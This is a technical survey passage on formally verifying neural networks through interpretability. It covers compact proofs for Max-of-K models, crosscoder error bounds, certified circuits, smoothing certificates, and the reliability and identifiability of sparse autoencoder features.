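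Shorter proofs with useful bounds depend on how the models work. The models attend more to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so for the input 10, 20, 58, 60, about 92% of the attention goes to 60 and nearly all the rest to 58.

The attention head outputs a weighted average of the tokens' contributions, so a model that is right whenever the largest number appears with copies of one other number is also right when it appears with a mixture of other numbers. The last token needs separate treatment because the model computes its attention from that position. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The work then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. This cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations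 than brute force, and the bound falls by less than five percentage points.

A proof with less than cubic growth cannot cover every combination of three numbers, so it has to bound some parts of the model separately, using the worst case for each. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is a number from 0 to 63. The sum is always zero, but adding the separate worst cases gives 0 − 63 = −63. Gross and colleagues reduce this error with the "mean+diff trick". They average one part over the variable that matters little to it, add this average to the other part before taking the worst case, and bound only the small remainder separately. In the example, the two parts then cancel exactly.

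| Proof | Operations (rounded to a power of 2) | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, with the mean+diff trick | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without it | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Quadratic treatment of the attention scores and of the direct path around the head | 2^21 | 28.3% |

A bound's tightness is also some evidence of how well the explanation behind it fits the model. Several of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter the closer a model came to meeting this assumption. An interpretation that leaves out part of the mechanism still gives a valid proof, but a weaker bound, because the proof must assume the worst case for everything unexplained.

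### Errors with no known structure

This worst-case treatment gives loose bounds when unexplained parts feed into one another. In the Max-of-K models, the table of attention scores between pairs of numbers is a product of four matrices. One simple component of the table, the preference for larger numbers, is about 620 times as large as the next, so replacing the table with that component causes little error. But a short proof should avoid multiplying out the matrices, so Gross and colleagues also simplified three of them separately. The bound on the combined error was then orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

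For example, suppose each of the four matrices has a main component of size 10 and a remainder of size 1. If main components and remainders never feed into each other, the product has a main component of size 10⁴ = 10,000 and a remainder of size 1. A verifier that uses only the sizes has to allow for every possible interaction, so its error bound is 11⁴ − 10⁴ = 4,641.

Gross and colleagues call this "compounding structureless errors". They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network fail to build up, even when measurements show that they don't. If they are right, understanding the features better would not be enough to produce short worst-case proofs. They suggest relaxing the guarantee from the worst case to the typical case, but the abstraction would then no longer be sound.

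### A proof from a crosscoder

The Max-of-K proofs took people who understood one particular task and wrote the arguments by hand. In *Interactions between crosscoder features*, Manning-Coe and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure that would work for any network with a suitable dictionary. The dictionary is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that covers many layers at once. It reads the activations of all of them, computes a single code u, and reconstructs each layer from that same code:

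u = σ(E₁h₁ + E₂h₂ + … + b),  ĥₗ = Dₗu,

where hₗ is now the whole activation of layer l, Eₗ and Dₗ are that layer's encoder and decoder matrices, and σ is the BatchTopK selection. A feature such as "the story has just begun" thus has one strength but a different direction in each layer.

The proof bounds the distance between the network's last activation h_N and the correct output y. In this simplified setting there is no attention between tokens, and the proof leaves out the steps that turn tokens into vectors and back. By the triangle inequality,

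‖h_N − y‖ ≤ ‖h_N − D_N u‖ + ‖D_N u − y‖.

The last term is easy to compute from u. The other is the crosscoder's error at the final layer, which the proof bounds one layer at a time. Let Fₗ be the function that layer l computes, so that hₗ = Fₗ(hₗ₋₁), and let Kₗ be its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two activations. If the error at layer l − 1 is at most εₗ₋₁, then

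‖hₗ − Dₗu‖ ≤ Kₗεₗ₋₁ + ‖Fₗ(Dₗ₋₁u) − Dₗu‖.

The term Kₗεₗ₋₁ is the error from layer l − 1 after layer l has scaled it. The remaining term is the new error at layer l, which Manning-Coe and colleagues call the feature transition error. It measures the difference between decoding the code at layer l − 1 and then running the real layer, and decoding the code directly at layer l.

How fast the bound grows depends mostly on K. Suppose the input reconstruction is perfect and each layer adds 0.1 of new error. With K = 2, the bound is 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two, 0.7 after three and 0.1 × (2¹² − 1) = 409.5 after twelve. With K = 1 it is only 1.2 after twelve layers, and with K = 0.5 it never reaches 0.2. Each transformer block adds a computed term to its input, so the easy estimate of the block's Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the constant of that term. This estimate is never less than 1, so a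 bound based on it keeps growing with depth. Better features help little, because even halving the new error at every layer would leave a bound of about 205 after twelve layers when K = 2.

The crosscoder's actual error at the twelfth layer may be far smaller, because training fits that layer directly. Running the network would give the exact error, but the proof would then save no work.

### Where the code comes from

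The encoder raises the same problem. It needs the activations of every layer, so computing u requires a full run of the network. Manning-Coe and colleagues avoid this in their appendix by supplying a vector u with each data point. The proof checks only that D₀u lies within ε₀ of the input x, so it doesn't matter how u was found. A poor choice of u loosens the bound but cannot make it false. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication.

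Producing the vectors still requires running the network once on every data point, and an input outside the dataset has none, so the procedure gives a guarantee over a finite dataset. The guarantee extends slightly further because the recursion uses nothing about x except its distance from D₀u. The same bound on the distance between h_N and D_N u therefore holds for every input within ε₀ of D₀u, a small region around each data point. However, the recursion multiplies this radius by K at each layer. With K = 2, a radius of 0.1 adds 0.1 × 2¹² = 409.6 to the bound after twelve layers.

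### How much features interact

To keep the proof short, the feature transition error also needs a cheap bound. Manning-Coe and colleagues give each feature v a function gᵥ that predicts its effect on the next layer from its own strength uᵥ alone. They then split the error in two:

‖F(Du) − D′u‖ ≤ ‖F(Du) − Σ gᵥ(uᵥ)‖ + ‖Σ gᵥ(uᵥ) − D′u‖,

where F is the layer, and D and D′ are the decoders before and after it. In the last term, each feature can be treated on its own. Its error depends on a single number, so a computer can work out a table of values in advance and look them up for each data point. The other term measures interaction, meaning everything that happens because several features are present together. If the features acted independently, it would be zero.

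For MLP layers there is an explicit formula. Let cⱼ be the amount that feature j contributes to the input of a particular neuron. The neuron's input is the sum of these contributions and a bias. With about 20 active features, this takes about 20 multiplications once the products of the weight and decoder matrices are available, instead of one for each of the 768 coordinates of the activation. For each neuron and data point, the feature with the largest contribution in absolute value is the dominant one, and the approximation keeps only that feature. The interaction between the dominant feature i and another feature j at neuron k is then

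I(i, j) = ‖wₖ‖ · |cⱼ| / N,

where wₖ is the vector of the neuron's outgoing weights and N is a scale factor that makes layers comparable.

The formula holds because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does. Suppose three features contribute 3.0, 0.5 and −0.4 to a neuron with no bias, and its outgoing weights have length 2. The neuron's true value is 3.1 and the approximation gives 3.0, so the actual error is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The bound adds the absolute values of the neglected contributions and gives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The dominant feature's share of the total absolute contribution is 3.0/3.9, or 77%.

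A more precise version keeps several dominant features and bounds their interactions separately. For a pair with contributions a and b, the interaction is ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b). This is zero when a and b have the same sign, so only features whose contributions have opposite signs interact. In the example, keeping both 3.0 and 0.5 reduces the bound from 1.8 to 0.8. The computation needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of features kept.

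Attention needs a different treatment. Before the softmax, the score between two positions is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. Each pair has a fixed coefficient that depends only on the weights and the decoder. In one example text, Manning-Coe and colleagues found a single pair with a much larger coefficient than the others. If most coefficients were negligible, a proof could ignore most pairs. They have not yet worked out how to handle the values that attention copies between positions, or considered layer normalisation in detail.

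### Results on a story-writing model

The main experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. The crosscoder has 1,536 latents and reconstructs activations at 17 places in the model's four blocks. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts on average for only 30% of the contributions to a neuron. Manning-Coe and colleagues therefore add a training penalty, weighted by λ, on all the other contributions.

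The share rises to 60% with essentially no increase in reconstruction loss. It reaches 80% at λ = 1,000, with about 20% more loss, and 92% at λ = 2,000, with 25% more. The features remain about as easy to describe in words.

The researchers removed all but the dominant feature at each neuron and measured how much of the model's performance remained. In the second layer, with λ = 200, the dominant features alone retained 63% of the loss recovered by the full reconstruction, compared with 10% in the ordinary crosscoder. Many features can still take part in processing one token, because the dominant feature may differ between neurons and between tokens.

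The harm is greater than the reconstruction loss suggests. At λ = 1,000, the full reconstruction in the second layer recovers only about half as much of the loss as the ordinary crosscoder's does. Recovery also falls with depth, from over 90% in the first layer to 13% in the last, even when every feature is kept. Recovery that low makes the last layer a poor basis for a proof, even if its features interact very little.

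Some computations also resist the penalty. A network that adds numbers modulo a fixed value uses neurons that each combine a sine and a cosine, and both carry information the network needs. There, reconstruction broke down once the dominant share passed 60%. In ordinary language models, the trade-off looked similar from Pythia-14M to Pythia-1B. (That is a factor of about 70 in size, although the paper calls it three orders of magnitude.)

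Manning-Coe and colleagues report that the bounds are informative for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. For the single layer, they cite a plot of the dominant share, which indicates that the interaction term is smaller but doesn't give a value for the bound. They present the proof as possible in principle and regard the interaction measure as their main result. The measure could be useful for abstraction even without the proof, because if a feature's effect on the next layer depends on few other features, a verifier can predict the next abstract state from a short list of predicates.

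### Certified circuits

Hadad and colleagues obtain bounds over continuous regions for parts of a network rather than for learned features. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is thought to account for some behaviour. To test one, researchers usually fix all the other components at constant values, such as zero or their averages, and compare the circuit's output with the full network's on sample inputs.

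A circuit can match a network on sampled inputs but differ from it on nearby ones. The earlier example network outputs ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x). A circuit that keeps only its first neuron matches it at x = 0.05, where both output 0.05. But at x = −0.05, only 0.1 away, the network outputs 0.1 and the circuit outputs 0.

A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's for every input within a distance ε of the given examples. Verifiers normally analyse one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the network and the circuit into a single larger network in which both receive the same input. The verifier then checks that the two outputs differ by at most δ. Because the halves share an input, it can account for how their outputs vary together, which would be lost if each output were bounded separately.

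Patching robustness is a harder test than fixing the components outside the circuit at constants. It allows those components to take any combination of values that the full network gives them on some input in a region. The paired encoding therefore has two inputs. The full network runs on one and supplies the values of the outside components, while the circuit runs on the other.

The search starts from the whole network and tries to remove components one at a time. The certified version keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the result is still robust, while the ordinary version checks only the sample inputs. The table shows the average results for input robustness, with at least 100 circuits per network.

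| Network | Components | Circuit size, from samples | Share of these that are robust | Circuit size, certified | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

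All the certified circuits are robust by construction. Most circuits found from samples are not, but one to three extra components are enough on average to make them robust. The results for patching are similar. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed the harder test, and the certified ones were at most about two components larger.

However, the tolerance is large. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the score of the correct class may differ by up to 2, which can change its odds by a factor of 7.4. The regions are also small, with MNIST pixels allowed to change by 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues allowed 0.05, the certified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons.

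They also prove that the search ends with a circuit that has no smaller robust circuit inside it, provided that adding components never makes a robust circuit fail. This assumption holds if the circuit is robust in both senses, the patching region contains the input region, and any values that different components can take separately can also occur together. Real networks may well violate the last condition. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) can each be positive, but never for the same x. The robustness certificates don't depend on this condition.

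### Comparing a network with its spliced copy

The components in these experiments are neurons and filters, not autoencoder features, but the same encoding could compare a network N with a copy N̂ in which the reconstruction ĥ replaces the activation h. The two share all the layers up to h, then continue separately. If a verifier proves that their outputs differ by at most δ over a region, this bounds the residual's effect on the output, not just the residual's length. Any property that N̂ satisfies with a margin greater than δ over that region then also holds for N there.

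The small network with the output y = h₁ − h₂ shows the advantage. Its inputs lie between 0 and 1, x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.2, and the autoencoder returns 0.8h. The goal is to prove that y > 0.1. The spliced copy's output is 0.8(h₁ − h₂), which is at least 0.16. If the verifier uses only the bounds of 0 and 0.2 on each coordinate of the residual, it can only show that the original output is at least 0.16 − 0.2 = −0.04, so the proof fails. In the paired encoding, the difference between the two outputs is 0.2(h₁ − h₂), which is at least 0.04. So y is at least 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2, which proves the claim.

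This construction may defeat its purpose, because the verifier has to analyse the original network, the autoencoder and a second set of later layers, which is harder than analysing the original alone. It would be worthwhile only if many later proofs could use the same δ and the spliced copy were much easier to reason about. A dictionary of 16,384 latents could also add as many as 16,384 neurons whose sign may be uncertain, though most of them would probably stay at zero over a small region. A ReLU autoencoder would be easier to handle than a JumpReLU one, whose latents jump from zero to θ when the score crosses the threshold, so two almost identical inputs near a jump can have clearly different reconstructions.

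### Smoothing certificates

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer. If that answer is frequent enough, it must stay the same for all inputs within a certain distance, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs have similar distributions. The method only requires running the model, not analysing its weights, so it can be used on networks much too large for a verifier.

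Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, apply smoothing to concept bottleneck models and ordinary classifiers. They use an image generator that maps a vector of random numbers through a layer of named concepts to a picture, so they can disturb the picture by shifting the vector or by switching concepts on and off.

For shifts, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the most frequent class has probability p_A under this noise and the runner-up has p_B, the smoothed classifier's answer is constant within the radius

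R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.13.

For concepts, the noise flips each one independently with probability ρ, and the certificate gives a number Δ of flips that cannot change the answer, whichever concepts they affect. Suppose ρ = 0.1 and two pictures differ in one concept. That concept's noisy value matches the first picture in 90% of the first picture's noisy copies, but in only 10% of the second's. Suppose also that a class wins on 95% of the first picture's noisy copies. In the worst case, these are the 90% in which the concept kept its value and half of the remaining 10%. The class would then win on 10% + 45% = 55% of the second picture's copies, which is still a majority. By this calculation, certifying even one flip requires a win rate above about 94%,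 unless the copies the class loses are known to be spread over several other classes.

Such a certificate covers a whole neighbourhood, but it holds only with high probability, because the win rate is estimated from random samples. Zhang and colleagues therefore state their concept certificate with a confidence of 1 − α. If α is 0.001, up to one certificate in a thousand may be false on average. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not the original, and only to pictures from the generator, not photographs.

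The experiments give little reason to expect a concept layer to improve robustness by itself. The concept bottleneck had the larger certified number of flips in one setting, and the ordinary classifier did in another. In uncertified tests on bird images, the bottleneck's predictions changed more often than the ordinary classifier's at every perturbation strength, but the difference was statistically significant only when five concepts were switched. With the attributes and classes of RIVAL10, both models were almost perfectly stable.

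The same method could in principle certify a latent, because "the latent exceeds τ" is a two-class classifier and its smoothed version would have a certified radius. A verifier would then have to use the smoothed predicate throughout the proof, and each region it relied on would add a small chance of error. For a language model, the noise would have to be added to the embeddings, and most of the certified neighbourhood would not correspond to any text.

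## Does a feature fire exactly when its named concept is present?

A theorem about a latent labelled "pedestrian" applies to real pedestrians only if the label is right. How closely the label has to fit depends on the theorem. For a latent i, a threshold τ and a property P of the output, consider two statements:

- whenever fᵢ(h) > τ, P holds;
- whenever the concept is present in the input, P holds.

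The first statement doesn't depend on the latent's label. The second follows from it only if the latent exceeds τ on every permitted input that contains the concept. If the latent misses one pedestrian, the network may accelerate towards that pedestrian without contradicting the first statement. False alarms are less serious. If the latent responds to lampposts as well as every pedestrian, the first statement is harder to prove because it also rules out accelerating near lampposts, but a proof would still cover every pedestrian.

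The effects of false alarms and misses are reversed when the concept appears in the conclusion, as in Con_spec's published results. Suppose a verifier proves that whenever the network answers "truck", the "wheels" latent exceeds τ. This guarantees wheels in the image only if the latent never exceeds τ without them. A single false alarm can therefore make the conclusion wrong, while misses only make the proof harder.

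So the two kinds of error need separate measures. A latent fires when its value exceeds the threshold. Its sensitivity, or recall, is the share of inputs with the concept that make it fire. Its specificity is the share of inputs without the concept that do not make it fire. Its precision is the share of firings in which the concept is present.

Precision can be low even when sensitivity and specificity are high. Suppose both are 90% and the concept is present in 1% of tokens. Among 10,000 tokens, the latent fires on 90 of the 100 that have the concept and on 990 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 90 of its 1,080 firings, about 8%, are correct. Raising precision to 90% would require a specificity of about 99.9%. Even then, the latent would miss one in ten of the tokens with the concept, so the second statement would not follow from the first.

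### How labels are made and scored

Dictionaries are too large for people to label by hand, so a program collects the texts on which a latent is most active, and a language model writes a short description of what those texts have in common. A second model receives the description and new texts, and predicts either which texts activate the latent or the latent's value at each token. The description's score measures how well these predictions match the latent's real activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a pipeline.

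A latent can score well and still make a poor predicate, because its strongest examples may not be typical. For example, a polysemantic latent might take values between 6 and 10 on Python import statements and between 1 and 3 on French place names. Its top 20 examples would all be Python imports, so its label would be "Python imports", and a test on other strong examples would confirm that label. But the predicate "the latent exceeds 0" would also be true of French place names. A threshold of 5 would separate the two concepts here, but no threshold would work if both produced the same range of values.

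Testing the label on weaker examples as well would reveal the second meaning, but the mix of test texts can still inflate the score. If half of the test texts contain the concept, the latent with 90% sensitivity and specificity has a precision of 90%, compared with 8% on ordinary text.

Misses are harder to detect, because the positive examples usually come from texts on which the latent fired. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, point out that most studies look only at the strongest examples, and that the more rigorous ones have mainly measured precision. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures misses by generating new texts that resemble a latent's activating examples and checking whether the latent fires on them too. Human judges could not tell the generated texts from real examples, yet many latents that seemed interpretable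 had poor sensitivity. Sensitivity may be lower than reported, because the study left out latents that stop firing when the text is cut short, which may favour simpler features, and because texts that resemble known examples do not test unusual ones.

### Splitting and absorption

Chanin and colleagues found a systematic cause of misses by studying a concept with a clear right answer, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples followed by a new word, and recorded the activation at that word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. For each probe, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. They repeated this for all the Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionaries with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

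None of the dictionaries did as well as the probes. The first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall when few latents were active per token, and low precision and high recall when many were active. A verifier who wants the second statement to hold should prefer high recall, as long as the false alarms don't make the first statement false.

One latent in layer 3 seems to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.81, so its recall is at least 68%, the value it would have if precision were perfect. The latent fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can name its first letter. Another latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction has a component along the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as large as the main latent's,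 but this latent is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount.

Chanin and colleagues found that setting the "short" latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect was no longer significant when they first removed the component along the probe's direction. The information about the first letter had moved into the latent for a single word, which is an example of what they call feature absorption.

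The sparsity penalty can be lower when a latent stays at zero on an input that contains its concept. Let d₀ and d₁ be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "starts with S" and "short". The word "short" starts with S, so its activation is d₀ + d₁. Using one latent for each direction gives a penalty of 2λ. The autoencoder can instead give the "short" latent the direction d₀ + d₁ and keep the "starts with S" latent at zero. The reconstruction is equally good, but the penalty is only √2λ, or about 1.41λ. To keep the "starts with S" latent at zero on "short", its encoder can use the direction d₀ − d₁, which gives a score of 0 for "short" and 1 for other words that start with S.

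Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the more specific latent absorbed the general one. The general latent's decoder direction was still correct, but its encoder missed cases where the specific feature was also present. A predicate depends on the encoder, so comparing decoder directions with a known concept would not reveal the problem.

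Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which one concept has several latents that are all easy to recognise. In layer 0, for example, one latent fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that begin with a capital "L". A verifier can handle splitting with the predicate "either latent fires", which is a union of two half-spaces. In principle the same approach works for absorption, but the union would need a latent for every absorbed word, and nobody knows in advance which words those are.

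The absorption rate is the share of words the probe gets right that show absorption. A word shows absorption when none of the letter's own latents fire on it and a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe, has by far the largest effect. The rate rises with dictionary size and falls as more latents are active per token. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They consider their measure an underestimate because it ignores cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly.

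Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Their autoencoder contains nested dictionaries, each of which has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. A general latent in the smallest dictionary then can't rely on a latent that exists only in a larger one to represent "short". This reduced absorption and made reconstruction only slightly worse. It helps someone who wants readable features, but a proof of the second statement needs a latent with no misses.

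Autoencoders can also fail to find a feature at all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on synthetic data with known true features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

### Latents compared with supervised probes

A linear probe is no harder to use in a proof than a latent. If the probe also fits the concept better, there is little reason to use a latent for a concept that the specification already names.

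In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding probes trained on latents to standard methods improves classification when data is scarce, classes are unbalanced, labels are wrong, or the test data differs from the training data. Probes on latents beat the standard methods on some datasets, but adding them brought no consistent gain. At first they seemed good at detecting spurious correlations and faulty datasets, but simple methods without an autoencoder did about as well. The researchers also found that latents handle shifts in the data poorly and fail to represent complex concepts. In a follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they call these results "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones and warn that a lower reconstruction loss may not mean better performance on such tasks.

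Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Sparse autoencoder latents did worse than linear probes, and because of this and parallel work, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues compared methods for detecting concepts in Gemma 2 models. Simple supervised methods did best, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive. One of the best methods just subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

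There is some contrary evidence. In a 2025 study by Gallifant and others, probes that used the whole dictionary beat the alternatives on safety-related data. Kantamneni and colleagues, who cite the study, object that these probes used latents from many tokens, while the competing probes used only one token.

Probes unsurprisingly win, since they learn from labelled examples of the concept they are tested on. But these results are all averages, and a single missed pedestrian invalidates the step to the second statement whether a probe or a latent misses it. A probe also requires someone to have thought of labelling the concept, whereas a dictionary may contain a useful distinction that nobody anticipated.

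### Supposed reasoning features

Reasoning is harder to check for than the first letter of a word. Several studies have identified reasoning features by looking for latents that are more active on written-out reasoning than on other text. But written-out reasoning also differs from other text in vocabulary and style. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether the latents respond to the reasoning or to the words.

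They used 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they kept the 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text, then inserted a few of each latent's most strongly activating tokens into the web text. This significantly raised the activity of 45–90% of the latents, depending on the combination. That range includes small effects of 0.2 standard deviations, and each latent's result comes from the most effective of several ways of inserting tokens. In the 14 combinations of the main experiments, the effect was large (at least 0.8 standard deviations) for 23–66% of the latents.

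Ma and colleagues used a language model to examine 248 of the remaining latents. For each latent, the model proposed a pattern that might activate it, wrote text with that pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased real reasoning to avoid the pattern. Text without reasoning counted as a false alarm if the latent's activation exceeded half its highest value on the original reasoning, and a paraphrase counted as a miss if the activation stayed below 5% of that highest value. This process produced both kinds of exception for the latents examined, and none of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

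This test is severe, because a capable model given ten rounds of searching could probably find exceptions to many good classifiers. Running the same search against a supervised probe would be a useful comparison. The severity is appropriate for a proof, because one exception is enough to invalidate it. Ma and colleagues also limit their claim to single latents. Reasoning may be spread over many latents, or represented in a way that no single direction captures.

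They offer a mathematical reason why sparsity might favour words over reasoning. Suppose an activation consists of a fixed cue of size 1, such as the word "wait", and a second part that varies from text to text. The second part also has a typical length of 1, but it is spread over 100 perpendicular directions, so its component along each is typically about 0.1. With the penalty λ = 0.4, the best sparse code moves every coefficient 0.2 closer to zero and removes those smaller than 0.2. The cue keeps a value of 0.8, while the second part keeps at most 5.4% of its average squared length. The model assumes a perfect dictionary and an idealised encoder, so it explains how the effect could arise but doesn't prove that it happens in real autoencoders.

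### Small changes in wording

A latent's activation can also change when the meaning of a text does not. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured this on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. Replacing one word with a synonym left only 66–73% of the most active latents in that group, but it didn't switch any of the individual latents they tracked on or off. The tracked latents were the most or least active for each text, so most of the turnover was presumably among latents with middling values. A higher threshold might therefore make a predicate more stable but cause more misses.

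Worst-case changes to a single token had a much larger effect. In most settings, over 60% of the selected latents changed state, and about 90% of the active ones could be switched off. The exceptions were the latents with the lowest values, which stayed off, probably because many of them never fire. The miss rate of linear probes for the text's general topic or sentiment rose by only 4.5 percentage points at most. This comparison favours the probes, because Li and colleagues chose the changes for their effect on the latents. Changes chosen for their effect on the probes could raise the miss rate considerably more.

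A single word can determine whether a concept is present, so a changed latent is not always an error. But most of these texts kept their general topic. For verification, the worst-case figures matter more than those for synonyms.

### Would another training run give the same predicates?

The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend partly on the random seed used to initialize its weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Only about 30% of the features were shared across runs. ReLU autoencoders had more features in common across seeds than TopK ones.

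The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that larger dictionaries contain some features that smaller ones lack, along with finer versions of features the smaller ones already had. They also trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, and it split single latents into parts, such as "scientist" and "Germany" for an Einstein latent. They did not identify a dictionary size that gives the basic units.

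None of this makes a proof unsound, since the theorem concerns the latents of one dictionary. But a proof about latent 6510 doesn't carry over to a dictionary with no matching latent. And if two runs produce "pedestrian" latents that fire on different images, at least one label is wrong.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that the latents got label scores similar to those from trained models. A random network still passes on information about which words it receives, so a latent can respond consistently to a word without reflecting anything the network has learned. A good label score is therefore weak evidence that the predicate describes a step in the network's computation.

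### When two dictionaries must agree

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when two runs must give nearly the same result. They first show that even an identical dictionary isn't enough. For example, four latents could have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is then the sum of the first two, and also about 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Both codes use two latents and reconstruct the activation exactly. So the predicate "latent 1 is active" could be true in one run and false in another that has learned the same dictionary.

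Their main theorem rules this out under six assumptions about both autoencoders, each of which uses k active latents per input.

1. Take the latents active on any two inputs together. Their directions must be close to perpendicular, so that ‖Dz‖² lies between (1 − δ)‖z‖² and (1 + δ)‖z‖² for every code z that uses only these latents, with δ < 1. D is the matrix of decoder directions.
2. For every latent, there are two inputs whose active sets have only that latent in common. For any two latents, there are also two inputs with no active latents in common, each of which activates one of the pair.
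3. The residual is never longer than ε, where ε is at most ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)) and α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²).
4. For each set of active latents, their values vary in all k dimensions. The constant ζ measures this variation.
5. Activations have a maximum length B.
6. For a given set of active latents, their values give the best possible reconstruction.

If these hold, the latents of one autoencoder can be matched to those of the other, up to sign, so that

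‖dᵢ ∓ d′ᵢ‖ ≤ 2ρ,  ‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ) + 2√k ρ(B + ε)/(1 − δ),

where ρ = (1 + 2/α) · 2√k ε/(ζ√(1 − δ)). Here d′ᵢ and z′ are the second autoencoder's directions and code after matching. Both bounds shrink to zero with the residual if the other constants stay fixed.

### The gap that Lean exposed

After a conference accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues translated the proof, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They found that the original fourth assumption was too weak. The proof needs k inputs with sufficiently varied codes that share one active set in the first autoencoder and also share one in the second. The original assumption guaranteed all of this except the shared set in the second autoencoder. With k = 2, for example, the second autoencoder might represent the two inputs with different pairs of latents, which leaves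 only one input for each pair.

The new assumption requires the codes to fill a region of positive volume. The second autoencoder has finitely many possible active sets, so at least one of them must cover a part of the region with positive volume, and that part contains k varied codes. Nelson and colleagues consider the assumption mild, but it could fail if, for example, the activations varied in fewer than k dimensions.

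Lean has confirmed the bounds on directions and codes, but not the volume argument that repairs the gap. The formal version replaces probability with simpler conditions, which nobody has formally derived from the new assumption. The work in Lean also showed that the sixth assumption and the second half of the second assumption are unnecessary.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a more limited result for dictionaries with a special structure. If an activation is a sum of at most k dictionary directions with a residual of exactly zero, only one code with at most k non-zero entries produces it. Two different codes of this kind differ in at most 2k entries, and the structure ensures that the dictionary never maps such a difference to zero. The result applies only to codes from one given dictionary.

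### Whether real activations meet the assumptions

Nelson and colleagues trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents, of which k = 40 are active at a time, on activations from the language model Pythia-160M, scaled to length 1. For this k, the third assumption requires ε to be at most ζ/152, even in the best case of δ = 0. Because the activations have length 1, ζ can't be much more than 1, so the residual can be at most about 0.7% as long as the activation. The measured squared errors imply residuals of 38–42%, about 60 times the limit. These figures are also averages, but the theorem requires the limit to hold for every input.

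The real requirement is much stricter, because the proof can guarantee only an extremely small ζ. The volume argument divides the region of codes by the number of possible active sets in the second autoencoder, and there are about 3 × 10^96 ways to choose 40 latents from 4,096.

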